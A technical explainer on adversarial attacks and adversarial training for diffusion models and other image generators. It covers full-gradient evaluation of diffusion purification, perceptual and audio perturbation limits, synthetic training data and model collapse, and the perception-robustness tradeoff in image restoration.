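Gradient checkpointing saves memory by recomputing activations instead of storing them, and it gives the same gradient. The forward pass stores only the state x_t and the random noise drawn at each step. The backward pass loads one state at a time, reruns that step with the saved noise, multiplies the step's derivative into the gradient and discards the activations. The noise must be reused because fresh noise would give the derivative of a different run. A 32-by-32 colour image takes up about 12 kilobytes, so storing hundreds of states takes little memory.

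The most careful measurements of this cost come from research on diffusion-based purification, a defence for classifiers. A diffusion model adds noise to an incoming image and then removes it, which is meant to remove any attacker's perturbation too, and the classifier labels the result. Testing the defence requires searching for the worst input through the whole denoising chain.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, did this with checkpointing. They compared it with ordinary back-propagation on an energy-based model, another kind of generator that improves an image in many small steps. Ordinary back-propagation used more memory with each step and ran out of memory on the graphics card beyond 150 steps. Checkpointing used the same amount of memory for any number of steps, up to the 1,500 of the full defence,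 but took about twice as long for the same number of steps.

Checkpointing does not reduce the number of network runs, though, and that number is the larger obstacle. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a purification test that ran the network 400,000 times for one tiny image, with 200 search steps, 20 random draws per step and 100 denoising steps per draw. Du and colleagues used 100 search steps and needed about 18 minutes per image. Training would take far more compute than testing. Even a seven-step search, as in the original CIFAR-10 training by Mądry and colleagues, would take about 1.3 minutes per image at that speed. One pass through the 50,000 training images would take about six weeks, and training needs many passes.

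Shortening the denoising chain reduces the computation in proportion. Li and colleagues also tested purification with a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise as it denoises. The defended classifier labelled 41.2% of attacked images correctly with 100 denoising steps, 42.2% with five and 41.4% with one. The longer chain slowed attacks but hardly improved the defence. A generator that needs only a few sampling steps should therefore take much less computation to search.

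### Averaging over random draws

The 20 draws per search step are there because the sampler is random. A gradient computed from one run leads to an input that fails with that run's particular noise, and it may work perfectly well with any other. The search is after an input that fails on average, so it averages the gradient over H separate runs:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[J(G(x,z))\big] \approx \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_x\, J\big(G(x,z_h)\big)$$

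Here G is the generator, x the input that the attacker controls and z_h the noise of run h. Averaging over H runs divides the random error by √H, so 20 runs cut it to a little over a fifth but take 20 times the computation. To check whether 20 runs were enough, Li and colleagues tried 40. Accuracy under attack moved from 45.83% to 45.64%, well within the variation between repeats.

The same difficulty arises for perturbations meant to stop people from copying a face or a style by fine-tuning a generator. The search for such a perturbation usually tries to raise the diffusion loss, computing each gradient from one randomly chosen noise level. *Make the Most of Everything* (2025) found that the loss fluctuated irregularly with this method, but rose steadily when each gradient combined several noise levels spread over the whole range.

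Chance also affects the final evaluation of an attack. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and evaluated each result with one random purification. The defended classifier got 48%, 57% and 58% of the images right. When they used 50 purifications per result, the figures were 55%, 57% and 58%. Careless evaluation can also make an attack look stronger than it is, for example if the evaluator counts a success as soon as one purification leads to a wrong classification. An earlier attack, DiffAttack, had reportedly cut accuracy to 46.88%, but when Du and colleagues reran it and evaluated it with 50 purifications, accuracy was 61.57%.

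### Approximate gradients and overstated robustness

Before checkpointing became common in this research, evaluators mostly saved memory by approximating the gradient. The adjoint method, a popular approximation, avoids storing the denoising chain by solving an extra equation backwards in time. Other approximations replace the chain with something simpler during the backward pass. Li and colleagues compared published evaluations of one purification defence with their own. All used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the defended classifier labelled about 90% of clean images correctly.

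| How the search computed its gradient | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| A simple stand-in for the denoising chain | 81.4% |
| The adjoint method, used in the original evaluation | 71.3% |
| Exact gradients, but too few search steps or random draws | 53.5% |
| A closer approximation of the chain | 51.1% |
| Exact gradients, 200 search steps, 20 draws | 45.8% |

The same defence looked weaker when the search was more thorough. Du and colleagues, working separately, measured a robust accuracy of 42.75% where the original evaluation had reported 70.64%. They found a larger drop for an energy-based purifier, with the classifier right on 49.8% of attacked images when the attack used a stand-in gradient and 6.1% when it used exact gradients. The adjoint method was also slower than exact gradients, taking 23 minutes per image against 18.

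The same error would do more harm in adversarial training, because the model learns from the inputs the search finds. If an approximate gradient leads to weak inputs, the model learns to resist them and then passes a test that uses the same approximation. One-step training of classifiers can fail in much the same way.

Some approximations are better than others. Dou and colleagues start from the fact that, with a deterministic sampler of N steps, the finished image equals the starting noise minus the sum of what every step removed:

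$$x_0 = x_N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_\theta\big(x_i, \tfrac{i}{N}\big)$$

Here u_θ is the direction in which the network moves the image at each step. To find the effect of the starting noise, they differentiate only the terms that contain x_N directly and treat the later states as fixed, so the computer needs to store the activations of only one step. This cut the computation by about 90% and often gave better results than the full gradient on tasks such as raising the score an automatic judge gives a picture, or perturbing a picture so that a classifier mislabels it.

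This is consistent with the purification results. A method for improving pictures only has to find a good improvement, and a gradient that neither explodes nor vanishes may well find one sooner. A claim of robustness is true only if no input is worse than the worst one the search found. It seems reasonable to use a shortcut gradient to find training examples, so long as the final test uses exact gradients and enough random draws.

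### Searching one step at a time

Trainers can avoid most of these costs because of the way diffusion models learn. The training loss is an average over separate steps, and each term needs only one run of the network. It never involves the sampling chain, because the state x_t comes straight from a real image by the mixing equation. For each image, the trainer can draw one step t and one noise sample, and search for the worst disturbance of that single state:

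$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le b} \big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,\,t)-\epsilon^{*}\big\|^2\right]$$

Here ε* is the correct prediction for the disturbed state, which the trainer can compute. A seven-step search now takes seven extra forward and backward passes, the same as for a classifier. A seven-step search through 100 sampling steps with 20 draws would take 14,000, not counting the recomputation that checkpointing adds. Wang and colleagues reduced the overhead further by alternating updates to the disturbance and the weights, which made training 2.6 times faster than with a multi-step search.

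The trainer doesn't have to average over random draws either. The maximum sits inside the expectation, so each search deals with one noise sample that stays fixed until the weights have been updated. Mathematically this makes the adversary stronger, because the average of the separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_\delta J(\delta,z)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[J(\delta,z)\big]$$

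An attacker who alters a photograph before the generator draws its noise must find one change that works for most draws, while the adversary in one-step training can tailor a change to each draw.

Li and colleagues tested whether fixing the noise helps when fine-tuning a diffusion model to purify images. Before fine-tuning, accuracy averaged over three types of attack was 49.1%. Fine-tuning raised it to 53.5% when both the step and the noise stayed fixed during each search, but to only 50.2% when the search redrew either one. A search whose target keeps changing seems to find poor training examples unless it averages over the random draws.

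Searching for an input that raises the loss at a single step leaves out the finished output. Such a disturbance may not affect that output much, since later steps may repair it. Yang and colleagues spent 100 search steps raising the one-step loss on an image, then purified the clean and perturbed versions 100 times each at two noise levels. The two input images differed far less than the purified outputs varied among themselves, and the two groups of outputs were more alike at the higher noise level. Attacks of this kind did not noticeably change how purified images looked, but they did leave a trace in the images' frequencies.

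Small errors at many steps can also add up. Suppose that each of 50 steps adds an error of length 1 to the picture. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum has length about 7, but if an attacker lines them up, it has length 50. A one-step search does not look for errors that line up across steps. The diffusion model that Briglia and colleagues trained on perturbed states still produced very poor images when an attacker disturbed all 1,000 steps. This is consistent with errors accumulating, although other explanations are possible.

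This shortcut works less well for forbidden content. When an odd prompt makes a generator produce a blocked picture, the denoising network may still be predicting the noise accurately at every step. The loss is then low, so a search for high loss will not be steered toward such prompts. The search needs a way to judge the content, which normally requires a finished picture.

*EasyTune* (2026), a method for fine-tuning generators of human motion, uses a judge to score the noisy, half-finished motion at each step and updates the model from each score separately. Its memory use stays constant, whereas that of earlier methods grew with the number of steps. The search for the worst input could work the same way, but it would first need a judge trained to recognise failures in noisy samples. Even a good judge would have little information at the earliest steps, when the sample is almost pure noise.

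## Making synthetic images, video and audio fit to train on

The inner search looks for inputs with a high loss, and those with the highest loss are often ones that no user would supply. With no limit on the changes, a search against an image editor would probably turn the photograph into coloured static, and the editor would then train on static. The permitted set S keeps the search close to real pictures and sounds. If S is poorly chosen, the network uses some of its fixed number of weights on strange inputs. A generator can also learn to produce strange outputs, because its task is to imitate its training data. The diffusion model in *Deceptive Diffusion* learned to draw altered digits in this way.

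### Pixel budgets and perceptual distance for images

A pixel budget is a crude measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes the values along every sharp edge by far more than 8/255, yet hardly anyone would see the difference. A change within the budget can also alter what the picture shows, as it did in some of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked. They used a strong attack meant for testing, but the weaker ten-step search used in training can have the same effect. It turned one picture of a horse into one that could equally show a dog.

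A perceptual distance tries to measure visible change directly. The best-known one, LPIPS, passes both pictures through an image classifier and compares the network's internal activations, collected and rescaled in a vector φ, instead of the pixels:

$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used this distance as the limit in adversarial training. Clipping each pixel is enough to enforce a pixel budget, but no such simple operation brings an image back within a perceptual one. Their search therefore subtracts a penalty, weighted by λ, once the distance exceeds the limit b:

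$$\max_{x'} \; L\big(f(x'), y\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x,x') - b\big)$$

To check how well the distance matches human perception, they showed people an original and an altered photograph for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the average LPIPS distance had a 0.94 correlation with the share of people who saw a difference. They then trained classifiers on 100 classes of ImageNet and attacked each one in five ways, using changes limited per pixel, changes limited in total length, distortions of the JPEG code, small warps, and shifts of colour. The last column counts an image only if the classifier withstood all five attacks on it.

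| Limit used in training | Clean images | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| Per-pixel budget | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| Total length of the change | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual distance | 72.6% | 32.5% |

The perceptually trained classifier had not trained on any of the five attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues explain its advantage by measuring the attacked images. Equally visible changes had very different pixel distances from the originals, so a pixel limit wide enough to include warps would also admit many badly corrupted images. The LPIPS distances of these changes were similar, and one moderate limit covered them all. Training on this wider set reduced accuracy on unaltered images to the lowest in the table.

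Unlike a pixel budget, an LPIPS limit also has the weakness that an attacker can fool the neural network that computes the distance. *R-LPIPS* (2023) introduced a version of the distance that is harder to fool and used it to limit attacks on a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier held up fairly well against attacks within the ordinary LPIPS limit but badly against attacks within the new one.

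A perceptual limit suits attacks on a photograph that a user supplies for editing. It is harder to justify for the intermediate states of a diffusion model, because the evidence that LPIPS matches human judgement comes from natural photographs, and half-noise states do not resemble them.

### Searching within a generator's own range

Another way to keep adversarial examples realistic is to let a generator make them. The search leaves the pixels alone and changes the vector z from which a generator G produces the picture:

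$$\max_{\|z'-z\| \le r} \; L\big(G(z')\big)$$

Every candidate is then something that G can produce, and changing z can turn a head or move a lamp, which a small limit on pixel changes would rule out. Ideally, every vector z gives a valid picture whose correct answer a program can work out. Kindermans and Staats achieved this with their drawings of curves because they wrote the drawing program.

A learned generator gives no such guarantee. Pasquini and colleagues found ordinary-looking vectors that made GANs trained on CIFAR-10 produce close copies of images from unrelated datasets. The radius r doesn't fix this, because it limits the distance between vectors, not how much the image visibly changes. A small change to the vector may turn a dog into another breed and make the old target wrong.

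The range also includes the generator's flaws and leaves out anything it never learned to produce. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) notes that synthetic images often contain artefacts and differ in overall distribution from real ones, and that training on them indiscriminately can make a classifier worse on new images. A search for high loss within the range may well select images with those artefacts, since the real data contains nothing like them.

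### Consistency between video frames

In video, the change in a perturbation between frames also has to be limited. Suppose a search runs separately on each frame and moves every pixel up or down by the full budget of 8 levels. If the directions in neighbouring frames are unrelated, a given pixel's perturbation jumps by 16 levels between frames half of the time. On a still wall filmed at 24 frames a second, this is visible as flicker, even though each frame would look acceptable as a photograph. A pattern that stays fixed over time uses the same budget without flickering.

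A generator trained on flickering clips could learn to produce flickering video. It could also learn to average neighbouring frames, which removes the flicker but blurs anything that moves.

Searches can avoid this by penalising change over time. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) attacks networks that recognise actions in video. Its search adds one colour shift to the whole of each frame and uses a penalty with two terms, where δ_t is the shift in frame t and T the number of frames:

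$$D(\delta) = \frac{1}{3T}\sum_t \|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\|^2 + \frac{1}{3T}\sum_t \|\delta_{t+1}-2\delta_t+\delta_{t-1}\|^2$$

The term on the left grows with any difference between consecutive frames. The term on the right is zero for a steady drift, such as a scene that slowly brightens, and large for a pattern that zigzags.

With this penalty, patterns made for a single video fooled one network on every video tested, and averaged 1.0% in size and 0.83% in frame-to-frame change. A single pattern meant to work on all videos needed about 15.5% and 15.7%, and it succeeded 93% of the time. Adversarial training makes a new perturbation for each clip, so the smaller, smoother per-video patterns are the relevant ones. These figures are for recognition networks, though, and don't measure the quality of a video generator trained on such clips. A colour shift over the whole frame is also the easy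 case, because a finer pattern would have to move with the objects in the scene to avoid looking like dirt on the lens.

### What a listener can hear

Digital audio is a list of numbers between −1 and 1, and an attacker's budget could limit how far each number moves. That limit is less closely tied to what people notice than a pixel budget is. For example, if a voice recording has a typical level of 0.1, an attack that uses a full budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) adds noise only 10 decibels quieter than the voice. Listeners would hear it as a hiss, most clearly in the pauses between words.

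Two properties of hearing account for most of the mismatch. First, the ear is far more sensitive to some pitches than to others. In ISO 226, the international standard for hearing thresholds, the faintest audible tone at 100 hertz needs about 42 times the sound pressure of the faintest one at 3,150 hertz. Second, a loud sound hides, or masks, fainter sounds at nearby frequencies, especially higher ones, and continues to do so for a fraction of a second after it stops. Music compression such as MP3 relies on masking to discard detail that nobody would hear.

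A limit based on masking splits the recording x into short moments t and frequency bands f, and computes for each cell the loudest sound M_x that would go unheard. The perturbation's power P_δ then has to stay below it:

$$P_\delta(t,f) \le M_x(t,f) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and } f$$

Under this rule the search may add a good deal beneath a drum hit but almost nothing in a silence. Qin, Carlini and colleagues applied the idea to speech recognition in 2019. All of their attacks made the recogniser transcribe the attacker's chosen sentence, and a listening study confirmed that the changes were close to inaudible. Training against such attacks is a further step, and Laidlaw and colleagues mentioned audio only as a possible extension of their perceptual adversarial training. As with video, results on recognisers don't show how a speech or music generator would sound after training within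 such a limit.

### Generated images for training robust classifiers

Trainers can also use a generator's images as ordinary training data, before any search alters them. Adversarial training needs far more examples than ordinary training, and a diffusion model can generate millions.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on better generated images makes a classifier more robust. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who fine-tuned an ImageNet generator.) They used EDM, a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set, to generate five million labelled images by specifying the class of each. An ordinary classifier scored the images, and they kept the top fifth of each class, one million in all. They then trained a mid-sized classifier with the TRADES loss on batches of 30% real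 and 70% generated images, using the same number of updates as without generated data. To vary image quality, they changed the number of sampling steps.

| Sampling steps | FID of the generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 91.01–91.12%* | 63.03% |

The starred range covers every setting from 20 to 40 steps, and the figure at 40 steps was 91.03%. Repeated runs of one setup varied by about 0.12 points, so the gap between the first two rows is far beyond chance, while the later gaps are small. Even the poor five-step images were useful, since the same classifier peaked at 54.4% under attack without any generated data.

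Much of the benefit comes from preventing overfitting. Without generated images, accuracy on attacked test images fell from that peak to 45.3% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. With a million generated images, the peak and final values were almost the same (63.4% and 63.5%). The gains for a classifier of this size had mostly levelled off by half a million images. A larger classifier trained on 50 million generated images reached 70.69%, compared with 66.11% for the best earlier result without outside data.

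Bartoldson and colleagues turned the effect of quality into a formula. They trained hundreds of classifiers on generated images of varying quality and fitted the loss L to the classifier's size N, the number of images D and the FID:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B'}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

A and B′ do not depend on N or D, but B′ varies with the FID. The last term is the loss that remains however large the classifier and the dataset become. It is about 0.74 at an FID of 14, 0.56 at 1.65 and 0.48 for perfect images. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to roughly 90% accuracy under attack. They used the formula to choose the classifier and dataset sizes and reached 73.71% with 500 million training samples, mostly generated. A classifier trained on generated images alone got 71.7%, better than the 2023 record.

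FID may not be the whole explanation. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that this could matter more than their quality. They did not test the idea, but it would help explain why the five-step images were useful. Generated data also helped with larger images. On ImageNet, four million generated images raised one classifier's accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 54.3%, with a perturbation budget half that used on CIFAR-10.

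### Why generators get worse on their own outputs

The same kind of data usually harms a generator. A classifier has to learn which label goes with a picture, so a dataset with too few pictures of rare dogs is still useful if the labels are right. A generator has to learn how common each kind of picture is, so it will copy that shortage.

A bell curve shows how the damage builds up. Suppose the "generator" is a normal distribution, and each round draws n points from it and fits a new distribution to them. The mean takes a small random step every round. The usual estimate of the variance comes out slightly too low on average, so after k rounds

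$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_k^2\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

*When AI Eats Itself* (2024) ran this loop with 10,000 points a round, and the mean wandered while the variance shrank. At that rate, losing a tenth of the variance takes about 1,000 rounds. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) traces part of the problem to this bias in the estimate and removes the bias to slow the collapse.

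Image generators have a stronger cause. Their samplers deliberately favour typical pictures, because typical pictures look better. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, write the distribution q that comes out of such a sampler as a reweighted version of the model's own distribution p, with a function f that rises with probability:

$$q(x) \propto f\big(\log p(x)\big)\,p(x)$$

For illustration, suppose q is proportional to p raised to the power 1.2 and 10% of the real pictures belong to a rare kind. Only 6.7% of the first round of outputs are of that kind, even if the model learned the data perfectly. The share falls to 4.1% for a second model trained on those outputs, 2.2% for a third and 0.4% for a fifth. Real generators lose quality as well as variety in such loops. *When AI Eats Itself* reports both losses in a GAN (StyleGAN) trained on cat pictures. It also reports that, in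 a simpler test, keeping only the best outputs each round reduced variety further. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) similarly summarises a 2024 result by Shumailov and colleagues, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear.

According to *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a model trained repeatedly on its own outputs won't drift too far if every round includes the original images, or if each round's outputs are added to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. Fresh real images, or an outside check on which outputs to keep, can prevent the decline in quality.

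### Training away from bad outputs

The decline is regular enough to be useful. Alemohammad and colleagues fine-tuned a generator briefly on its own outputs, which moved its weights from θ_r to worse ones, θ_s. They then started again from θ_r and moved the weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_r - w\,(\theta_s - \theta_r), \qquad w > 0$$

When the sampler favours typical pictures and the model is already good, the training update from generated data provably points away from the one that real data would give, so reversing it helps. On CIFAR-10, reversing the update from 6,000 generated images improved a diffusion model's FID from 1.78 to 1.38. The same method improved a strong ImageNet generator's FID from 1.28 to 1.02. The new models covered more of the variety in real images, but each picture was somewhat less realistic. The theory predicts that reversing the update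 would do harm if the sampler favoured unusual pictures.

When Alemohammad and colleagues replaced the generated images with real photographs corrupted by, for example, noise or blur, FID did not improve. The images had to contain the model's own errors to improve FID; poor quality alone was not enough.

In September 2026, Batsell, Walker and Baraniuk (2026), in *Improving Generative Model Self-Training with Geometrically Modified Outputs*, made those errors larger on purpose. They worked with one-step generators, which turn a random vector z into a picture in a single run. Near any z, the picture equals Jz + b, where the matrix J records how each output number responds to each input number. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on of J measure how strongly the picture responds in each of its main directions. When a generator trains on its own outputs, a few directions come to dominate. Batsell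 and colleagues imitated this by moving a share α of the strength of all the other directions into the leading one:

$$\tilde\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \alpha\sum_{k\ge2}\sigma_k^2, \qquad \tilde\sigma_k^2 = (1-\alpha)\,\sigma_k^2 \;\; (k \ge 2)$$

They generated altered pictures with the new values, fine-tuned on them and reversed the update as before. Reversing an update lowered one ImageNet generator's FID from 8.34 to 7.32 with its ordinary outputs, and to 6.25 with altered ones. FID was lower with altered outputs for all five generators, although two of the gains were 0.05 or less. Random noise of the same size did not work as well. The alteration follows a fixed formula rather than an inner search that maximises a loss, but it also makes a model's faults easier to train against. The experiments covered only images.

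### Where the training target comes from

A training example needs a target for the loss as well as a realistic input. The target is the output that the model should have produced, and a trainer can compute it exactly, copy it from a frozen model or generate it.

Exact targets come from the way the trainer builds the input. In flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, the trainer mixes a real image x₀ with noise ε in proportions 1 − t and t, and the network predicts the direction from image to noise:

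$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v^* = \epsilon - x_0$$

The target v* doesn't depend on any model's output, and neither does the target for a denoising network trained on disturbed states, unless x₀ is itself a generated image. In that case the calculation is still exact, but it describes the wrong data.

A frozen model can supply training targets when no formula gives them. For example, when developers fine-tune a generator to block some content, they often keep it close to the original model's behaviour on a set of ordinary prompts, called the retain set. Huang and colleagues instead used a frozen diffusion model to help train a classifier on attacked images. An extra loss term pulled the classifier's internal activations towards those of the diffusion model on the same images before the attack. This raised accuracy under attack from 71.31% to 72.03% in their best CIFAR-10 setup.

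The choice of frozen model mattered. In a smaller setup, copying the diffusion model's activations gave 64.09%, compared with 63.35% without copying. Copying activations from a network of the same design, trained to classify noisy images, gave 62.62%. A copied target passes on the original's mistakes, but they stay the same size throughout training because the original never changes.

Generated targets do not have that protection. If the model being trained also generates the targets, it trains on its own errors, as in the loop with the rare pictures. The inner search makes this worse because it selects the inputs on which the generator does badly, and the outputs for those inputs are the least suitable as training examples.

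Comparing against the output for the clean input, as the stability term in TRADES does, avoids that problem. But a generator that returned the same grey image for every input would have zero stability loss, so training also needs a term that ties the outputs to real data.

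## Why robustness can cost output quality

A stability term can work against the part of the loss that rewards realistic outputs. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) studied a common kind of model that recovers a picture from a blurred, shrunken or noisy copy and always returns the same output for the same input. They proved that the better such a model's outputs are, the more sensitive it must be to small changes in its input.

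### The theorem for deterministic image restoration

Let X be the original picture, Y the damaged copy and f the model, so that f(Y) is the restored picture. The Lipschitz constant of f is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{y_1 \ne y_2} \frac{\|f(y_1) - f(y_2)\|}{\|y_1 - y_2\|}$$

If the constant is 50, some change to the input alters the output about 50 times as much. The theorem puts a floor under it:

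$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

W measures how good the model is, and lower is better. It is the Wasserstein distance between two large sets of pairs. Each pair in the first set contains an original and its damaged copy, and in the second set the model's output replaces the original. The distance is the smallest average distance the pairs in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For W to be small, the outputs must look like real pictures and also be believable originals for their own inputs. A model that ignored its input and returned a random real photograph would meet only the first requirement.

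The positive constants m₁ and m₂ depend on the pictures and the type of damage, and the same values apply to every model whose W is below some chosen limit. As W approaches zero, the minimum sensitivity rises without bound, though slowly, since cutting W to a hundredth multiplies the first term by ten. When W is large, the right-hand side is negative, so the theorem doesn't restrict the model's sensitivity. The theorem gives no values for the constants on photographs, so nobody can use it to calculate how sensitive a particular model must be.

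The damage must also lose information, so that some damaged copies have more than one possible original. Shrinking a photograph to a quarter of its width and height does this, because it leaves one pixel for every sixteen. If the photograph were only turned upside down, no information would be lost, and a model could undo the change perfectly while staying stable.

### The idea of the proof

Suppose a blurred face could belong to a man with a beard or to a clean-shaven man, and the two sharp originals are a distance β apart. The pile of true pairs then contains this blurred face with each original. If W is small, most true pairs have one of the model's pairs close by, say within a distance r. The model must therefore return something close to the beard for one input near the blurred face, and something close to the bare chin for another. Those two inputs are at most 2r apart, and the two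 outputs are at least β − 2r apart, so

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\ge\; \frac{\beta - 2r}{2r} = \frac{\beta}{2r} - 1$$

With β = 10 and r = 0.5, the ratio is at least 9. With r = 0.05 it is at least 99.

The theorem has a square root because W is an average, so a few pairs can be much farther apart than W. In the simplest version, Markov's inequality limits the share of pairs farther apart than t√W to at most √W/t, for any positive t. Setting r = t√W, with t large enough, leaves close matches for both originals and gives m₁ = β/(2t) and m₂ = 1 when all distances are Euclidean. The rest of the proof shows that any damage that loses information produces enough ambiguous inputs for this argument to work.

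The theorem guarantees that sensitive inputs exist, but they could be rare. Whether a typical input is sensitive is a question for experiments.

### A worked case with one number

The conflict appears even when the image is a single number. Let X be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = X + N, where N is independent noise with the same distribution. Y then has variance 2, and given Y, X is normally distributed with mean Y/2 and variance 0.5. The table compares three ways to estimate X.

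| Estimate | Variance of the output | Covariance with Y | Output change per unit of input change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True X | 1 | 1 | | |
| Y/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Y/2 plus fresh noise of variance 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Y/2 is the average of all the originals that could have produced Y, so it is the best guess on average. It is also stable, but its outputs have only half the variance of the originals. In a picture, the missing variance appears as blur, because averaging many sharp faces that fit the same damaged photograph produces a soft face.

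Y/√2 has the right variance, so its outputs have the same distribution as X. It is also stable, but its relation to Y is wrong. The noise it removes, Y − Y/√2, has a variance of 0.17, while the real noise has a variance of 1, so most of the noise stays in the output. Its mean squared error at an input y is 0.5 + 0.043y², which grows with the size of the input and exceeds the last estimate's error once |y| is above about 3.4.

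This estimate is an important limit on the theorem. A deterministic model can be stable and produce perfectly realistic outputs if those outputs don't have to fit their inputs. The theorem allows this because W compares input-output pairs, and here the outputs are paired with the wrong inputs.

The last estimate draws new random noise every time. Its variance and covariance are correct, and because everything is normally distributed, the whole joint distribution is too, so W is zero. Changing Y by 0.1 changes the output by 0.05 if the added noise stays the same. The extra noise doubles the mean squared error compared with Y/2, so the method is a poor choice for getting the single most accurate answer.

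A deterministic model can only imitate the noise by changing quickly as Y changes. Consider the function

$$f(y) = \frac{y}{2} + \sin(10y)$$

The sine wave has variance 0.5 and almost no covariance with Y, so the function matches both figures in the table. But the function's steepest slope is 10.5, compared with 0.5 for the estimate that uses real noise. The outputs still don't follow a bell curve around Y/2, and a closer match would need a wave with a different shape and a higher frequency.

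Ohayon and colleagues found much the same in a small network they trained on this problem. They trained it against a discriminator that received the input and output together, and they penalized changes in the output caused by small random changes to the input. With little or no penalty, the network learned a steep zigzag and came close to the true joint distribution. A heavier penalty produced a smoother curve that was further from that distribution.

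### Tests on super-resolution and face restoration

Ohayon and colleagues then tested 14 published super-resolution models, which enlarge a picture to four times its width and height, on 100 photographs with three kinds of damage. They used a multi-step gradient attack that changed each input pixel by at most one grey level out of 255, too little for anyone to notice. They averaged the ratio of output change to input change over the photographs.

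W was estimated with Joint FID, an adaptation of FID. The pictures were cut into 46,500 patches, each restored patch and its damaged counterpart were passed through Inception, and their features were joined. Joint FID compares these joined features with the corresponding ones for the original photographs, so it penalises outputs that look real but don't match their inputs.

For all three kinds of damage, models with a lower (better) joint FID tended to be more sensitive. Precision and recall, which compare the same features in a different way, gave a similar pattern. The main plots omit the models farthest from the trend, which appear only in an appendix, so the trend looks tidier than it is. However, a lower bound on sensitivity does allow models that are both sensitive and unrealistic. The models differ in design and training, so the comparison can't show that better quality caused the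 sensitivity.

In a second test, GFPGAN, a deterministic model that restores faces with convincing detail, enlarged 1,000 noisy portraits from 32 by 32 pixels to 512 by 512. An attack altered each small portrait by up to 16 grey levels to make a classifier label the restored face "female". A different classifier labelled 61.2% of the original photographs female, 63.3% of the faces GFPGAN restored without an attack, and 72.2% of those it restored after one. Some of the attacked faces had gained make-up or jewellery.

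For comparison, Ohayon and colleagues trained a model called RRDB on the same faces to minimise only the average pixel error, which gives blurrier pictures. The attack failed to steer RRDB as it had steered GFPGAN, and the share of faces labelled female went from 59.1% to 56.9%. But the labels of RRDB's restored faces were no more reliable, because the attack changed 12.8% of them (5.3% from male to female and 7.5% the other way), compared with 9.7% for GFPGAN. When the attack aimed for older faces, the average predicted age rose by 6.5 years for GFPGAN and by 3.9 for RRDB.

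When an attacker slightly alters the input to GFPGAN, the output can still be a reasonable restoration, because many different faces are consistent with a 32 by 32 pixel portrait. Ohayon and colleagues used this to get several answers from a model that normally gives one. They searched for tiny input changes that moved the output as far as possible from the earlier outputs, and got faces with different hair and apparent gender that all seemed to fit the input. The model's sensitivity to small input changes can therefore serve as a source of random variation, but an attacker can also use it to choose the output.

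### What randomness changes

A model that draws a random vector, called the seed, for each output doesn't need to be sensitive to its input, because the seed can supply the variety. But some users want a deterministic model. A radiologist, for example, would not want two different readings of one scan.

Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, tested this on GANs that filled in the missing upper three quarters of a face. They trained a deterministic and a random version of the same network, each with and without adversarial training. During adversarial training, a five-step inner search looked for a barely noticeable input change that moved the output as far as possible, averaged over ten seeds for the random version. In the table, recall is roughly the share of real pictures that resemble something the model can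 produce. The similarity row compares outputs before and after an attack, in decibels, and higher values mean more stable outputs.

| | Deterministic, ordinary | Deterministic, robust | Random, ordinary | Random, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 14.37 | 39.09 | 14.10 | 19.27 |
| Recall | 0.382 | 0.022 | 0.388 | 0.268 |
| Similarity under attack | 3.5 | 23.7 | 6.9 | 26.2 |
| Spread of outputs for one input | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.105 |

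Adversarial training made both versions much more stable, but the deterministic version's FID nearly tripled and its recall fell almost to zero. The random version's FID rose by five points, a smaller but still real loss.

The bottom row helps explain the difference. Before adversarial training, the random network's output barely depended on its seed, and its variety came from sensitivity to the input, as in a deterministic network. Adversarial training prevented the network from getting variety this way, and it began to use the seed.

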